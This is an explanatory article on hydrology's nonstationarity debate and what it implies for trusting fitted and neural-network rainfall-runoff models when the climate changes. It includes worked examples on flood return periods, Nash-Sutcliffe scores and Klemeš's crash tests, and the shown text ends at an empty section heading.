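# What hydrology's nonstationarity debate teaches about trusting learned models in a changing world

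## How rivers are predicted from past records

Hydrologists predict how much water a river will carry by fitting models to past records of weather and river flow. This method assumes stationarity, which roughly means that the chances of wet, dry and extreme years stay the same over time. Climate change has weakened that assumption, and hydrologists disagree about how much. Neural networks trained on river records have also begun to outperform the older models, which use equations to describe how water is stored and moves. Engineers and forecasters must therefore decide whether a model that did well on past records deserves trust in conditions those records don't include. Users of learned models in other fields face a similar decision, but hydrologists have long records and a physical law against which they can check every prediction.

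### The water balance

A catchment is the land area that drains to one point on a river. Rain and snow bring water in. It leaves through the river, as runoff, or through the air, as evapotranspiration, which is evaporation from soil and open water plus the water that plants take up and release. The rest stays behind in soil, groundwater, snow and lakes. Over any period, therefore:

precipitation = runoff + evapotranspiration + change in storage

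Hydrologists usually give each term as a depth of water spread over the whole catchment, so that 1 mm means one litre per square metre. Healy, Winter and colleagues (2007), in *Water Budgets*, give a year's figures for Seabrook, New Jersey:

1,108 mm = 378 mm + 730 mm + 0 mm

About a third of the precipitation became runoff. Storage ended the year where it began but varied a good deal in between. July had more precipitation than March (112 mm against 102 mm) but much less runoff (8 mm against 81 mm). The difference is explained by evapotranspiration, which took 147 mm in July, more than the month's rain, and only 16 mm in March. To capture this, a model has to track how wet the catchment already is as well as today's rain.

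Precipitation can affect a river's flow for more than a year. The German environment agency's national water balance, *Wasserbilanz für Deutschland* (Umweltbundesamt, 2026), reports that Germany received less precipitation in 2024 than in 2023 (322 billion cubic metres against 343 billion), but that more runoff formed on its territory (125 billion against 104 billion). Precipitation exceeded runoff and evaporation combined by about 33 billion cubic metres in 2023 and fell short of them by about 13 billion in 2024. Some of the water in the rivers in 2024 had probably fallen the year before.

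Runoff is also often a small difference between two larger quantities, rainfall and evaporation, which makes it sensitive to changes in either. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, studied 216 catchments in south-east Australia where on average only 15% of the rainfall becomes runoff. In most of them, the mean rainfall of a decade could be 10% above or below the long-term mean. The corresponding changes in streamflow reached 50%.

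The water balance is exact, but its terms are measured with error. *Hydrologic Budget of the Beaverdam Creek Basin Maryland* (Rasmussen and Andreasen, 1959) reports two years of weekly readings of rainfall, streamflow, pond levels, soil moisture and the water table in 25 wells in a small Maryland catchment. Rasmussen and Andreasen still had to infer evapotranspiration from the other terms. Their budget came to 36.1% runoff, 60.7% evapotranspiration and 3.2% added storage. Most catchments have records of little besides weather and river flow, so a model can match the runoff while dividing the remaining water wrongly between evapotranspiration and storage, and the mistake may stay hidden until the climate changes.

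### What the predictions are for

A flood forecaster needs to know the height and timing of a peak hours or days ahead. Forecasters can correct the model with each new gauge reading, so a slow drift in its output does limited harm, but a peak that arrives six hours earlier than forecast can be disastrous.

Water allocation depends on volume, and dry spells matter more to it than floods. A manager dividing a season's water among towns, farms and wetlands can tolerate a model that predicts a peak on the wrong day, but if it predicts 10% too much flow every day, the manager will allocate water that does not arrive.

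A dam's designer has to size its spillway, the channel that releases excess water, for a flood that may be larger than any on record. However well a model predicts a river's flow on ordinary days, it may still get such a flood wrong.

Climate projections estimate river flow decades ahead, under weather without precedent in the catchment. Learned models outperform conventional ones in forecasting and in catchments without gauges, but Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, single out climate projection as the use where their superiority remains unclear. There are no future observations to test against, and conventional models don't provide a firm benchmark because those that perform alike on the historical record can give widely different projections.

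### Process-based, learned and hybrid models

A process-based model represents stores and flows of water with equations. The simplest version is a single leaking bucket. Let *S* be the water in the bucket at the start of a day, *P* the day's precipitation, *Q* the runoff and *E* the evapotranspiration. PET is potential evapotranspiration, the evaporation and plant water use that would occur if water were not limiting. Then:

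*Q* = *k* × *S*

*E* = PET × *S* / *S*max

*S* tomorrow = *S* + *P* − *Q* − *E*

Suppose the bucket can hold 200 mm (*S*max), holds 100 mm now, and leaks 5% of its contents a day (*k* = 0.05). On a dry day with a PET of 4 mm, 5 mm goes to the river and 2 mm to the air. The bucket starts the next day at 93 mm, and runoff drops to 4.65 mm. The river recedes gradually after rain, as real rivers do, and the water balance holds by construction. But nobody can measure *k* or *S*max in the field, because neither corresponds to a single physical object. Hydrologists call such simple models conceptual. Those in practical use have a few more parts. Of the three models that Coron and colleagues tested, the French model GR4J has two stores and four adjustable parameters, and SIMHYD has four stores and seven parameters.

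A learned model, usually a neural network, derives the relation between inputs and runoff entirely from data, with no prescribed equations for soil, snow or groundwater. The standard choice is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries a memory from one time step to the next. This memory can serve the same function as the bucket's storage, although the network does not label it as water. Researchers commonly train one network on many catchments. For rivers that drain to the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River, Wi and Steinschneider supplied daily weather and fixed descriptions of each catchment, such as its slope, soils and land cover. A network trained on many climates may learn from warm catchments how cooler ones will respond to warming. However, a standard LSTM does not enforce the water balance, so the runoff it predicts over a long period can exceed the rainfall.

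Hybrid models combine the two approaches. Some researchers feed the output of a process-based model into a neural network as an extra input. Others keep the process-based model's stores and flows but let a network supply parts of the calculation, or they alter the network itself so that it cannot release more water than it has received. They build in physical laws because these should still hold in a climate that no one has recorded. But the law has to be relevant, and imposing it can reduce accuracy. Wi and Steinschneider cite cases in which such changes made a network perform worse than a standard LSTM, and others in which they helped.

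### Calibration, validation and the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches observations. For the bucket, a computer can try many pairs of *k* and *S*max and keep the pair with the smallest error. For a neural network, this step is called training and adjusts far more numbers. A close match on the calibration data is weak evidence that either model will predict new data well, because a flexible model can fit the chance features of a particular record along with its regularities.

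Hydrologists therefore follow calibration with validation, in which they freeze the model's parameters and run it on data they held back. Wi and Steinschneider trained their models on the years 2000 to 2010 and tested them on 2011 to 2017. They also reserved 71 of their 212 catchments for testing. These tests show how well a model predicts in new weather and in new places. But if the weather in the test years resembles that in the training years, good results are little evidence that the model will work in a different climate.

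The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − simulated)² / Σ(observed − observed mean)²

Both sums run over all the days in the test. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that does no better than predicting the observed mean every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In *Crash tests for hydrological models*, Andréassian and colleagues (2009) ran GR4J on 600 French catchments and got a median score of 0.80 in ordinary validation.

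A single score can hide the error that matters most to a particular user. Take four days of invented runoff, in millimetres, and two models:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 20 | |
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 19 | 0.81 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 24 | 0.85 |

Model B has the higher score but overstates the total volume by 20%, while Model A is only 5% short, so a water manager should prefer A. Day 3 accounts for most of the reduction in Model A's score, because NSE squares the errors and so gives a 2 mm miss four times the weight of a 1 mm miss. Errors tend to be largest when the river is high, so NSE tends to favor models that predict floods well over models that predict droughts well. Andréassian and colleagues reduced this effect by taking the square root of the flows before computing the score.

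### Return periods

Designers and regulators often need the probability of a large flood rather than a day-by-day simulation. They express it as a return period, the inverse of the probability that a flood of at least a given size occurs in any year. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, so it can occur two years running. According to the US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, US regulators chose this level as a fair balance between protecting the public and regulating too strictly.

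Hydrologists estimate the size of such a flood by collecting the highest flow of each year at a gauge and fitting a probability distribution to those peaks. USGS's *Floods* gives ten years of data as the minimum. A record that short cannot show directly what happens once a century, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond the data. One very large flood in the record can change that curve considerably.

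The chance of at least one flood over several years is one minus the chance of having none. If the yearly probability of a flood is 1%, the chance of having none in 30 years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one is about 26%. If the yearly probability is 2%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

If a change in climate has doubled the yearly probability of a flood since hydrologists drew the flood map, a homeowner on the edge of the floodplain who reads "100-year flood" on the map faces a 45% risk over 30 years but believes it is 26%. Both percentages assume that the probability is the same every year and that one year's flood does not affect the next year's chances.

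### How a changed world can defeat a fitted model

Any fitted model approximates a relation between inputs, such as rain and temperature, and an output, here runoff. In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the true relation stays the same, and concept shift means that the relation itself changes.

Covariate shift can take the inputs outside the recorded range. On 30 June 2024, extreme rain and heavy snowmelt drove the Maggia at Bignasco, in southern Switzerland, to 945 cubic metres per second. The highest flow in 42 years of measurements had been 647, according to the Swiss environment office's *Annuaire hydrologique de la Suisse 2024* (FOEN, 2025). A model calibrated on the earlier record would have had no example of conditions that produce so much water, so its prediction would have depended on how its equations or network extrapolated.

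Covariate shift can also break the correlation between inputs, even when each stays within its familiar range. In the Great Lakes catchments that Wi and Steinschneider studied, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (PET) rise and fall together through the seasons because warm months are also sunny, but warming raises the temperature without a matching rise in sunshine. A learned model can predict the historical record well by using temperature as a proxy for evaporation, but it will then overestimate water loss as the climate warms. Adding catchments from warmer regions may not fix this, since temperature and PET are correlated there too.

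Concept shift means that a catchment responds differently to the same weather. During the drought in south-east Australia from about 1997 to 2009, many catchments changed their behaviour, and *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought*, a study of five conceptual models in 155 Australian catchments, reports that the models overestimated flow. People can also cause such a change. Roads and roofs keep rain from soaking in, so when a suburb replaces fields, more water runs off from the same storm. USGS explains that the effect is strongest for small floods, because in the largest ones the soil is already saturated and nearly all the rain runs off anyway.

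Whether a change counts as a concept shift or a change in the inputs depends partly on what data the model receives. A new suburb is a concept shift for a model that receives only weather data. If the model also receives an up-to-date map of paved land, the suburb is a change in the inputs, which the model may handle well if its training data include other suburbs. The land-cover data in the Great Lakes study came from satellite images of 2010 and 2011, so they would not have included paving laid later.

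When Coron and colleagues calibrated models on a wetter period and ran them on a drier one, the models overestimated mean runoff. This could happen because a model's equations extrapolate badly to dry weather or because the catchment has begun to respond differently, and we can't tell which from the runoff error alone. Better equations or a more varied training record may fix the extrapolation. If the catchment has changed, even a model that perfectly described its earlier behavior will be wrong.

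## Deciding whether the past record still describes the future

Anyone using a model in a changed climate must first judge whether the record behind it still applies. Hydrologists have argued about this since 2008, when seven scientists declared in the journal *Science* that stationarity was dead. They disagree partly about what "stationarity" means and partly about how much evidence of change engineers should require before they stop treating past data as a guide. The answer to the second question affects how large engineers make dams, culverts and levees.

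### What stationarity means

Stationarity is a property of a stochastic process, a mathematical model in which a random variable stands for the quantity of interest at each point in time. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2014), trace the definition to the mathematicians Khinchin and Kolmogorov in the 1930s. A process *x* is stationary if the two sets of values

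*x*(*t*₁), *x*(*t*₂), …, *x*(*t*ₙ)

*x*(*t*₁ + τ), *x*(*t*₂ + τ), …, *x*(*t*ₙ + τ)

have the same joint probability distribution for every choice of *n*, of the times *t* and of the shift τ.

A joint distribution covers combinations of values as well as single ones. If a river's annual runoff is stationary, the chance of a year below 200 mm is the same in 1950 and 2050, and so is the chance of three such years in a row. The runoff may still vary enormously from year to year. Because runoff also differs between seasons, hydrologists usually let the distribution change within the year, as long as it repeats every twelve months.

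Both sides of the dispute split a changing process into a deterministic part and a stationary random part. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, write it as

*Z*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) + *b*(*t*) × *z*(*t*)

where *a* and *b* are fixed functions of time and *z* is a stationary random process. The function *a* sets the level and *b* the spread. Suppose a river's mean runoff starts at 300 mm and falls by 1 mm a year, while the ordinary variation between wet and dry years stays as it was. Then *a* is 300 − *t*, *b* is 1, and *Z* is nonstationary even though *z* is stationary.

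If the level changes at random instead, the process can still be stationary. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014), take a random variable with standard deviation σ₁ and replace its fixed mean with a second random variable, drawn afresh at each time step, with standard deviation σ₂. The combined process has a constant mean and a constant standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so values of 30 and 40 give 50. It is stationary, though its mean seems to shift all the time. The unpredictable shifts make the process more variable without giving it a trend, and much of the later argument depends on this result.

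### The claim of 2008

In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) described stationarity more loosely, as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability". Water engineers learn this assumption in training and estimate the envelope from instrument records. Milly and colleagues argued that climate change had become too large and too widespread for planners to keep assuming stationarity by default.

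The answer mattered because, according to a summary by Milly and colleagues, the world was spending over half a trillion US dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades. Planners knew about climate change but had been slow to update their methods because they found climate projections vague and not credible. In May 2007, the US Senate had rejected an amendment that would have required the Army Corps of Engineers to account for climate change in its water projects.

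Hydrologists were already used to other kinds of nonstationarity. Dams, land drainage, deforestation, groundwater pumping and urban growth all change how a river behaves, and engineers have adjusted their calculations for these changes for a century or more. In their 2015 paper, Milly and colleagues explain why they treat climate change separately. An engineer who wants to know what a new suburb will do to a stream can study that one catchment, borrow methods that worked in others, and test them by hindcasting, which means using them to predict a past change whose outcome is already known. With climate change, the system to be modelled is the whole globe, even if the question is about one small river, and there is no other globe to learn from. The change is also too slow, and has so far been too weak relative to background variation, for anyone to observe it well before having to act on it.

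The main reasons to expect change came from physics. As the climate warms, the atmosphere holds more water vapour, less precipitation falls as snow, evapotranspiration changes, and shifts in atmospheric circulation change where rain falls. Some of these effects reach remote catchments where people have made no local changes.

### Whether change has to be predictable

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari objected that the 2008 paper had misused the term. In their view, stationarity and nonstationarity are properties of models, not of real rivers, which change all the time and on all time scales. They argue that a hydrologist should choose between a stationary and a nonstationary model by asking whether the change can be predicted deterministically. If it can't, the hydrologist should use a stationary model with enough variability to cover it.

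The test is demanding because a modeller has to derive the function of time by reasoning, rather than by fitting it to the data, and then validate it on data not used to build the model. A planned dam passes easily, as does urban growth if someone has recorded how the paved area expanded. Even in these cases, the two authors often prefer to correct the old record, for instance by calculating what past flows would have been with the dam in place, and then fit a stationary model to the corrected data.

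An artificial series of 1,000 values, the first 150 of which stand for the past, shows the danger of reading change directly from a record. The values jump upward at time 70 and drop somewhat at time 120. Common statistical practice would divide the record into three periods, each with its own mean. But a stationary process generated the whole series, and the three means don't help predict when the next jump will come or how large it will be. They also make the future look more certain than it is, because a nonstationary model treats part of the past variation as explained, even if the explanation is spurious.

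A stationary model can still use recent conditions. For a short-term forecast, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would start from the current local average and use a reduced variance. For a long-term one, they would return to the long-term average and the full variance. The forecast changes with time even though the underlying process is stationary.

Two of the objections carry less weight. According to Milly and colleagues, Matalas (2012) held that under nonstationarity, stationary random components are absent or secondary. The decomposition above shows that they need not be, since *Z* still contains *z* unchanged. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also argue that a nonstationary process rules out learning from data, because averages over time no longer converge on the true expected value. This is a serious difficulty when the deterministic part is unknown, but a hydrologist who knows it can subtract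 it and analyse the remainder with ordinary statistics, as when correcting a flow record for a dam.

### How persistence imitates a trend

Wet years tend to follow wet years, and dry decades sometimes follow dry decades. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence. Lins and Cohn (2011) cited it as a reason to doubt reported trends, since flow in a persistent but stationary river can drift up or down for a long time before returning to its average.

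The Hurst coefficient, *H*, measures how strong the persistence is. It is 0.5 when the years are independent, and it approaches 1 as the memory gets stronger. In the standard model of such a process, the variance of a mean taken over *n* years is

σ² / *n*^(2−2*H*)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. For independent years the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes the familiar σ²/*n*. It follows that *n* years of a persistent record fix the mean only as well as *n*^(2−2*H*) independent years would. With *H* = 0.8 and a century of data, that is 100^0.4, or about 6.3 years.

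Suppose a hypothetical river has a mean annual runoff of 300 mm and a standard deviation of 100 mm. If its years were independent, a century of measurements would give the mean with a standard error of 10 mm and a 95% interval of about 280 to 320 mm. With long-term persistence (a Hurst coefficient *H* of 0.8), the standard error is 40 mm and the interval is about 222 to 378 mm. Reducing that standard error to 10 mm would take 100,000 years of measurements.

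The same effect makes it hard to tell whether the mean has changed. A simple check is to compare the average of the first 50 years with that of the last 50. The variance of the difference between two neighbouring averages of *m* years each is

4σ² × *m*^(2*H*−2) × (1 − 2^(2*H*−2))

For the invented river, this gives a standard deviation of 20 mm if the years are independent and 45 mm if *H* is 0.8. A conventional test at the 5% level detects a change when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, which is 39 mm for independent years and 88 mm for persistent ones. The table gives the chance of each kind of mistake, first if the mean has stayed the same and then if it has dropped by 60 mm, a fifth of the runoff. The calculations assume normally distributed runoff and a known *H*.

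| The years are | The test assumes | False alarm, if the mean is unchanged | Missed change, if the mean fell by 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independence | 5% | 15% |
| Persistent | Independence | 38% | 31% |
| Persistent | Persistence | 5% | 73% |

A test that ignores persistence gives a false alarm in more than a third of cases, which is the mistake that worried Lins and Cohn. Allowing for persistence brings the false alarm rate back to 5%, but the test then misses almost three out of four real drops. In practice, a hydrologist also has to estimate *H* from the same short record, which makes matters worse.

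Records of real floods are hard to read for similar reasons. Cohn told a National Academies workshop that flood data from about 1,500 US gauges, in areas largely unaffected by development, showed essentially no trends. Climate models implied that some changes should have been visible by then. At two-thirds of the sites, the largest flow of the year was changing by less than 1% a year. Cohn suggested that one explanation for the lack of trends was that peak flows vary much more than average flows. But a limit of 1% a year is not very reassuring to a designer, because a steady rise at that rate would make floods 64% larger after 50 years.

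Persistence is also not the right explanation for every long anomaly, since in the Australian drought many of the catchments themselves had changed.

### The case for acting before the statistics are clear

In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues accepted that persistence can make a stationary process look nonstationary, and that observed data alone can hardly ever refute stationarity once a statistician allows for long-term dependence. But they concluded that a test that almost never detects change will also miss real change, and that missing a trend has harmful consequences. They cite Vogel and colleagues (2013), who relate the probability of missing a trend to the chance that society will be unprepared for it.

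A statistical test normally assumes that nothing has changed unless there is strong evidence otherwise. That is reasonable when there is no particular reason to expect change, but Milly and colleagues argue that physics gives one here. If human activity is warming the climate, the water cycle must be changing, and the effect will grow over the decades that engineers are designing for. It could matter over the life of a dam even though it is still too small today to distinguish from natural variation.

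This is a strong argument against treating the lack of a significant trend as proof that nothing is happening, but it is a much weaker guide to what will happen on a given river. Thermodynamics gives good grounds for expecting some change, but the size and even the direction of the change in a particular catchment's floods depend on local rain, snow and soil. Milly and colleagues concede most of this. They note that climate models disagree widely, share biases and represent many processes imperfectly, and they treat each projection as a sample of a possible future, subject to error and dependent on assumed emissions. They reject designing from climate models alone as far-fetched.

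They also deny having suggested that anyone could read the effect of climate change from river records alone. Their estimate of a trend would combine climate theory, models, data analysis and expert opinion. This partly meets Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's demand for deductive reasoning, but not their demand for validation on independent data, because the relevant data don't exist yet.

### Words and practice

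Some of the disagreement comes from unclear terms. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis call stationarity immortal because even a nonstationary model leaves residuals (the differences between its output and the data) that have to be treated as stationary. Milly and colleagues agree, and explain that they declared stationarity dead for quantities such as annual streamflow (*Z*) and did not object to using it to describe the residuals (*z*).

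A proposal to widen the margin of error has led to another argument about terminology. Lins and Cohn suggested recognizing the extra uncertainty that human influence on the climate may bring, and Koutsoyiannis and Montanari advise using a stationary model with larger uncertainty when there are no credible predictions. Milly and colleagues reply that if the spread is wider in the future than it was in the record, the distribution has changed over time, which makes it nonstationary by the formal definition. A defender of the stationary view could answer that the model of the future is itself stationary and only differs from the model of the past. An engineer using that model would calculate the same flood whether it was called stationary or nonstationary.

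Both sides accept a good deal:

- Every hydrological model leaves some variation unexplained, and describing it takes a random component that is stationary.
- A record of ordinary length cannot settle by itself whether the underlying distribution is changing.
- Known human works, such as dams and paved land, can justify a nonstationary model.
- Extra parameters make estimates more variable, and climate projections contain errors that a designer has to include.
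- Measurement has to continue. In the Potsdam Institute's *21st century water management*, a statement on the 2008 paper, models serve to synthesize observations and can never replace them.

Hydrologists still disagree about what to do when physics gives reason to expect a change but nobody can verify its size. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis treat this as a problem of model selection. A correct nonstationary model reduces bias, the systematic error that comes from assuming no change, but its additional parameters increase the variance of the estimate, which can make a structure more expensive. If the model relies on unreliable projections, the bias may get worse too, and the engineer would have done better to keep the stationary model.

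Milly and colleagues answer that reliability is a matter of degree. Even models of urbanization's effects are not perfectly reliable, and engineers use them anyway. Leaving climate change out of a calculation because it is hard to quantify amounts to assuming its effect is zero. But they have no finished replacement for stationarity and call finding one a major challenge. They also share the worry that abandoning accepted methods for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure.

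### What the choice does to a design flood

The design flood is the flood that a structure must be able to withstand. Suppose an invented river has 50 years of annual peaks with a median of 500 cubic metres per second (m³/s). Suppose also that the base-10 logarithms of the peaks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.20. The median is 2.70 on this scale, and a flood with a 1% yearly probability lies 2.326 standard deviations above it:

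2.70 + 2.326 × 0.20 = 3.165

This corresponds to about 1,460 m³/s, which is the 100-year flood if nothing changes.

Suppose climate projections imply that flood peaks will be 10% larger during the life of the structure. The 100-year flood then rises by 10% as well. A designer who thinks the projections are too unreliable to show the direction of change might instead allow for an unknown shift with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale (roughly a quarter up or a fifth down). The formula for a random mean then gives a total standard deviation of √(0.20² + 0.10²), or 0.224.

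| Assumption about the future | 100-year flood |
|---|---|
| Same as the record | 1,460 m³/s |
| All peaks 10% larger | 1,610 m³/s |
| No predicted direction, but an uncertain shift | 1,660 m³/s |

The cautious stationary estimate is higher than the nonstationary one, but this depends on the assumed uncertainty. With half as much uncertainty, the stationary estimate would be 1,510 m³/s. A preference for stationarity leads to a smaller spillway only if the engineer keeps the old spread as well as the old mean. The same unknown shift would also affect every year of a structure's life, so engineers could not calculate the chance of a flood over several decades by multiplying yearly probabilities as though they were independent.

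If the engineer ignores a real 10% increase and builds for 1,460 m³/s, the yearly chance of a flood exceeding the design is 1.7% rather than 1%, or about once in 59 years on average instead of once in 100. Over a 50-year service life, the chance of at least one such flood rises from 39% to 58%.

But the estimate itself is uncertain. With only 50 independent years of data, the 90% interval around 1,460 m³/s runs from about 1,190 to 1,800, even if the climate is stable and the distribution has exactly the assumed shape. The 10% shift is well within that interval. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argue that uncertainty dominates the distribution of extremes, and in this example it clearly does. That is no reason to leave out the shift, however, because sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, whereas ignoring a real increase in floods biases it towards building too small.

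Fitting a trend to the river's own record, the most obvious correction for the change, would probably make the estimate worse here. Suppose the engineer needs the median peak 30 years after the record ends. The standard error is 0.14 times the spread of the annual values if the engineer fits a constant, and 0.55 times if the engineer fits a straight line. The line's error is larger because small errors in the slope grow with distance from the data. When both bias and variance are counted, the line gives the better estimate only if the true median changes by more than about 28% between the middle of the record and the target year. For a change of 10%, the engineer would do better to ignore the trend.

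This supports Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's argument that extra parameters add uncertainty. It also shows why Milly and colleagues want information from outside the record. A physically based estimate of the shift improves the design if its error is smaller than the shift itself, even when the river's data show no significant trend. The two sides disagree about whether current projections are that accurate for a particular river.

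### American design rules in 2026

The United States has begun to change its rules for floods and rainfall, but at different speeds. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), known as Bulletin 17C, sets out the standard procedure for estimating floods from gauge records. This is the same Cohn who, with Lins, warned about persistence. As of May 2026, the latest entry in the bulletin's version history was a set of small corrections from May 2019.

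*Flood-frequency analysis in the Midwest* (2023), a US Geological Survey study, explains that the Bulletin 17C procedure assumes floods have a constant mean, variance and skew (the lopsidedness of the distribution) in catchments without major alterations such as dams or urban growth. Another report from the agency, *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, points out that Bulletin 17C gives no guidance on what to do when this assumption fails, and that ignoring the failure can produce poor estimates of design floods.

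The Army Corps of Engineers now requires its staff to assess long-term change for every project that relies on stationary statistics, including flood frequencies and the curves that relate the intensity of rain to its duration and rarity (USACE, 2026). The Senate had declined to impose a comparable requirement in 2007. An assessment does not by itself change the design flood, but the engineer must now give reasons for trusting the record.

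The UK government's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* covers method in more detail. It explains how to fit several candidate models and choose among them, then separately adjust the result for future climate change, and finally compare it with conventional estimates. Choosing among candidates is close to what Montanari and Koutsoyiannis ask for, and the climate adjustment adds the outside information that Milly and colleagues want.

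Engineers use an atlas from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that gives the depth of rain to expect from a storm of a given duration and probability. Many building codes and drainage standards refer to it. The current edition, Atlas 14, assumes stationarity. Its successor, Atlas 15, will drop that assumption and come in two volumes. Volume 1 will estimate present-day rainfall, allowing for trends in past observations. Volume 2 will multiply those estimates by factors from climate models to give values through 2100.

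The arrangement separates two kinds of evidence that deserve different degrees of trust, so a user who doubts the climate models can use only Volume 1. According to NOAA's questions for reviewers, Volume 2 is to give estimates for levels of global warming between 1.5 and 5 °C. These estimates relate heavy rain to warming without forecasting when a given level will arrive, so the designer has to decide how much warming to plan for.

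NOAA has applied both approaches to Montana. In 2024 it issued a new volume of Atlas 14 covering Montana, Idaho and Wyoming, and that September it released a trial version of Atlas 15 for Montana alone. According to the Daily Herald's *NOAA was developing tool to help communities prepare for extreme rainfall* (2025), the trial version projected that 100-year rainfall there could intensify by more than a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm) per hour if warming continues on its current path.

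Both atlases depend on accurate observations. While preparing another volume of Atlas 14, for the mid-Atlantic states, NOAA staff found that someone had digitized an 11.10-inch rainfall reading as 1.10. The reading came from Murfreesboro, North Carolina, during Hurricane Floyd in September 1999. NOAA's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) notes that losing one of the highest values in a record can significantly affect the estimates. Such an error can also distort an apparent trend, so checking the readings comes before any test for stationarity.

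Atlas 15 is behind schedule. In spring 2025 the US Commerce Secretary ordered a review of Volume 2, which stopped work on the climate projections. By August NOAA had confirmed that both volumes would go ahead, the Association of State Floodplain Managers reported in *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead*. At that point NOAA planned to release preliminary estimates for the 48 contiguous states at the beginning of 2026, but in May 2026 it expected to release them by September. Atlas 14, which assumes an unchanging climate, remains the national standard until NOAA publishes the new estimates after public review.

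## Testing a model on a climate it was not fitted to

No one can yet test a model against the climate of 2060, but most long records contain wet and dry spells. A hydrologist can calibrate a model on the wet years, run it on the dry ones and measure its error. If it predicts the dry years badly, there is little reason to trust it under a larger change in climate. *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models* (Klemeš, 1986) organized such tests into a scheme that hydrologists still refer to.

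### Klemeš's four tests

Klemeš prescribed harder tests for harder modelling tasks. The choice of test depends on whether the catchment being modelled has a flow record for calibration and whether its climate will stay similar to the climate during the record.

| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Use that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Part of a catchment's record | Another part of the same record | Same catchment, similar climate |
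| Proxy-basin | One catchment | A neighbouring catchment | Ungauged catchment, similar climate |
| Differential split-sample | Years with one climate | Years with a contrasting climate, same catchment | Same catchment, changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Years with one climate | Years with a contrasting climate, neighbouring catchment | Ungauged catchment, changed climate |

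The hydrologist should run each test in both directions. In a split-sample test, the hydrologist calibrates the model on the first half of the record and tests it on the second, then swaps the halves. To check whether a model can predict flow in an ungauged catchment C, the hydrologist picks two gauged neighbours, A and B, calibrates on A and tests on B, then does the reverse. If the model will be used to project flow in a drier climate, the most important test is to calibrate on wet years and test on dry ones. The same method can test a model across a change in land use, for instance by using the years before and after a forest was cleared.

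A water agency planning for a drier climate on a gauged river therefore needs the differential test, even if its model did well in ordinary validation.

Klemeš called the power of these tests "rather modest" and considered even complete success necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model. The tests measure only how closely simulated runoff matches observed runoff, so a wrong split between evapotranspiration and storage can go unnoticed until a stronger climate contrast exposes it.

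A hydrologist learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, though failure doesn't always mean the model's equations are wrong. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Note*, cite Fowler and colleagues (2018), who found that the result of a differential test also depends on how the model is calibrated. Equations that failed might therefore have passed with different parameter values.

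Early applications gave mixed results. In *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* (1996), Refsgaard and Knudsen tested three models on three catchments in Zimbabwe. The simplest was a conceptual model, and the most complex represented the physics of water movement across the whole catchment. According to Nicolle and colleagues, the ordinary and differential tests led to much the same conclusions there, whereas Donnelly-Makowecki and Moore (1999) found the differential test better at distinguishing between four storm models.

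### Four tests on 600 French catchments

More than twenty years after Klemeš's paper, most hydrologists still ran only the split-sample test. Andréassian and colleagues suspected that disappointing results put model developers off the harder tests. As evidence, they presented the scores Le Moine (2008) got by running the four-parameter model GR4J through the whole scheme on 600 French catchments. The scores are NSE values for the square root of flow.

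| Test | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Differential split-sample | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Proxy-basin | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Changing the climate lowered the median score by only 0.01, while moving to a new catchment lowered it by 0.25. In the new catchments, a quarter of the scores were below 0.17, which is little better than predicting the mean flow every day. When the new catchment also had a different climate, the drop was 0.01 larger.

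The large drop shows how much GR4J depends on local flow data. Calibration adjusts its parameters to the catchment's soils and geology, and even to errors in the local rain gauges. Parameters from a neighbouring catchment are fitted to that catchment's conditions and gauge errors instead.

The small drop is encouraging for GR4J in France, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The test could use only the contrasts in the French records. NSE can also stay high despite an error in volume, as the earlier four-day example showed, so a model could predict too much water in every dry period and lose little of its score.

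Learned models also do worse in new places. In *EvoBench*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 162 US catchments into six groups of similar catchments, trained models on five groups and tested them on the sixth. An LSTM's median NSE fell from 0.67 to 0.48. HBV, a simple conceptual model, had a smaller drop, from 0.48 to 0.42, when its parameters came from other catchments, but it still scored below the LSTM.

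Andréassian and colleagues compare these trials to car crash tests, which manufacturers don't design only for the roads of their home country. They want model developers to look just as hard for the conditions in which a model fails. They add that a user may reasonably prefer a model that scores slightly lower on the local record if it has done well in harsher tests elsewhere.

### Testing every pair of decades

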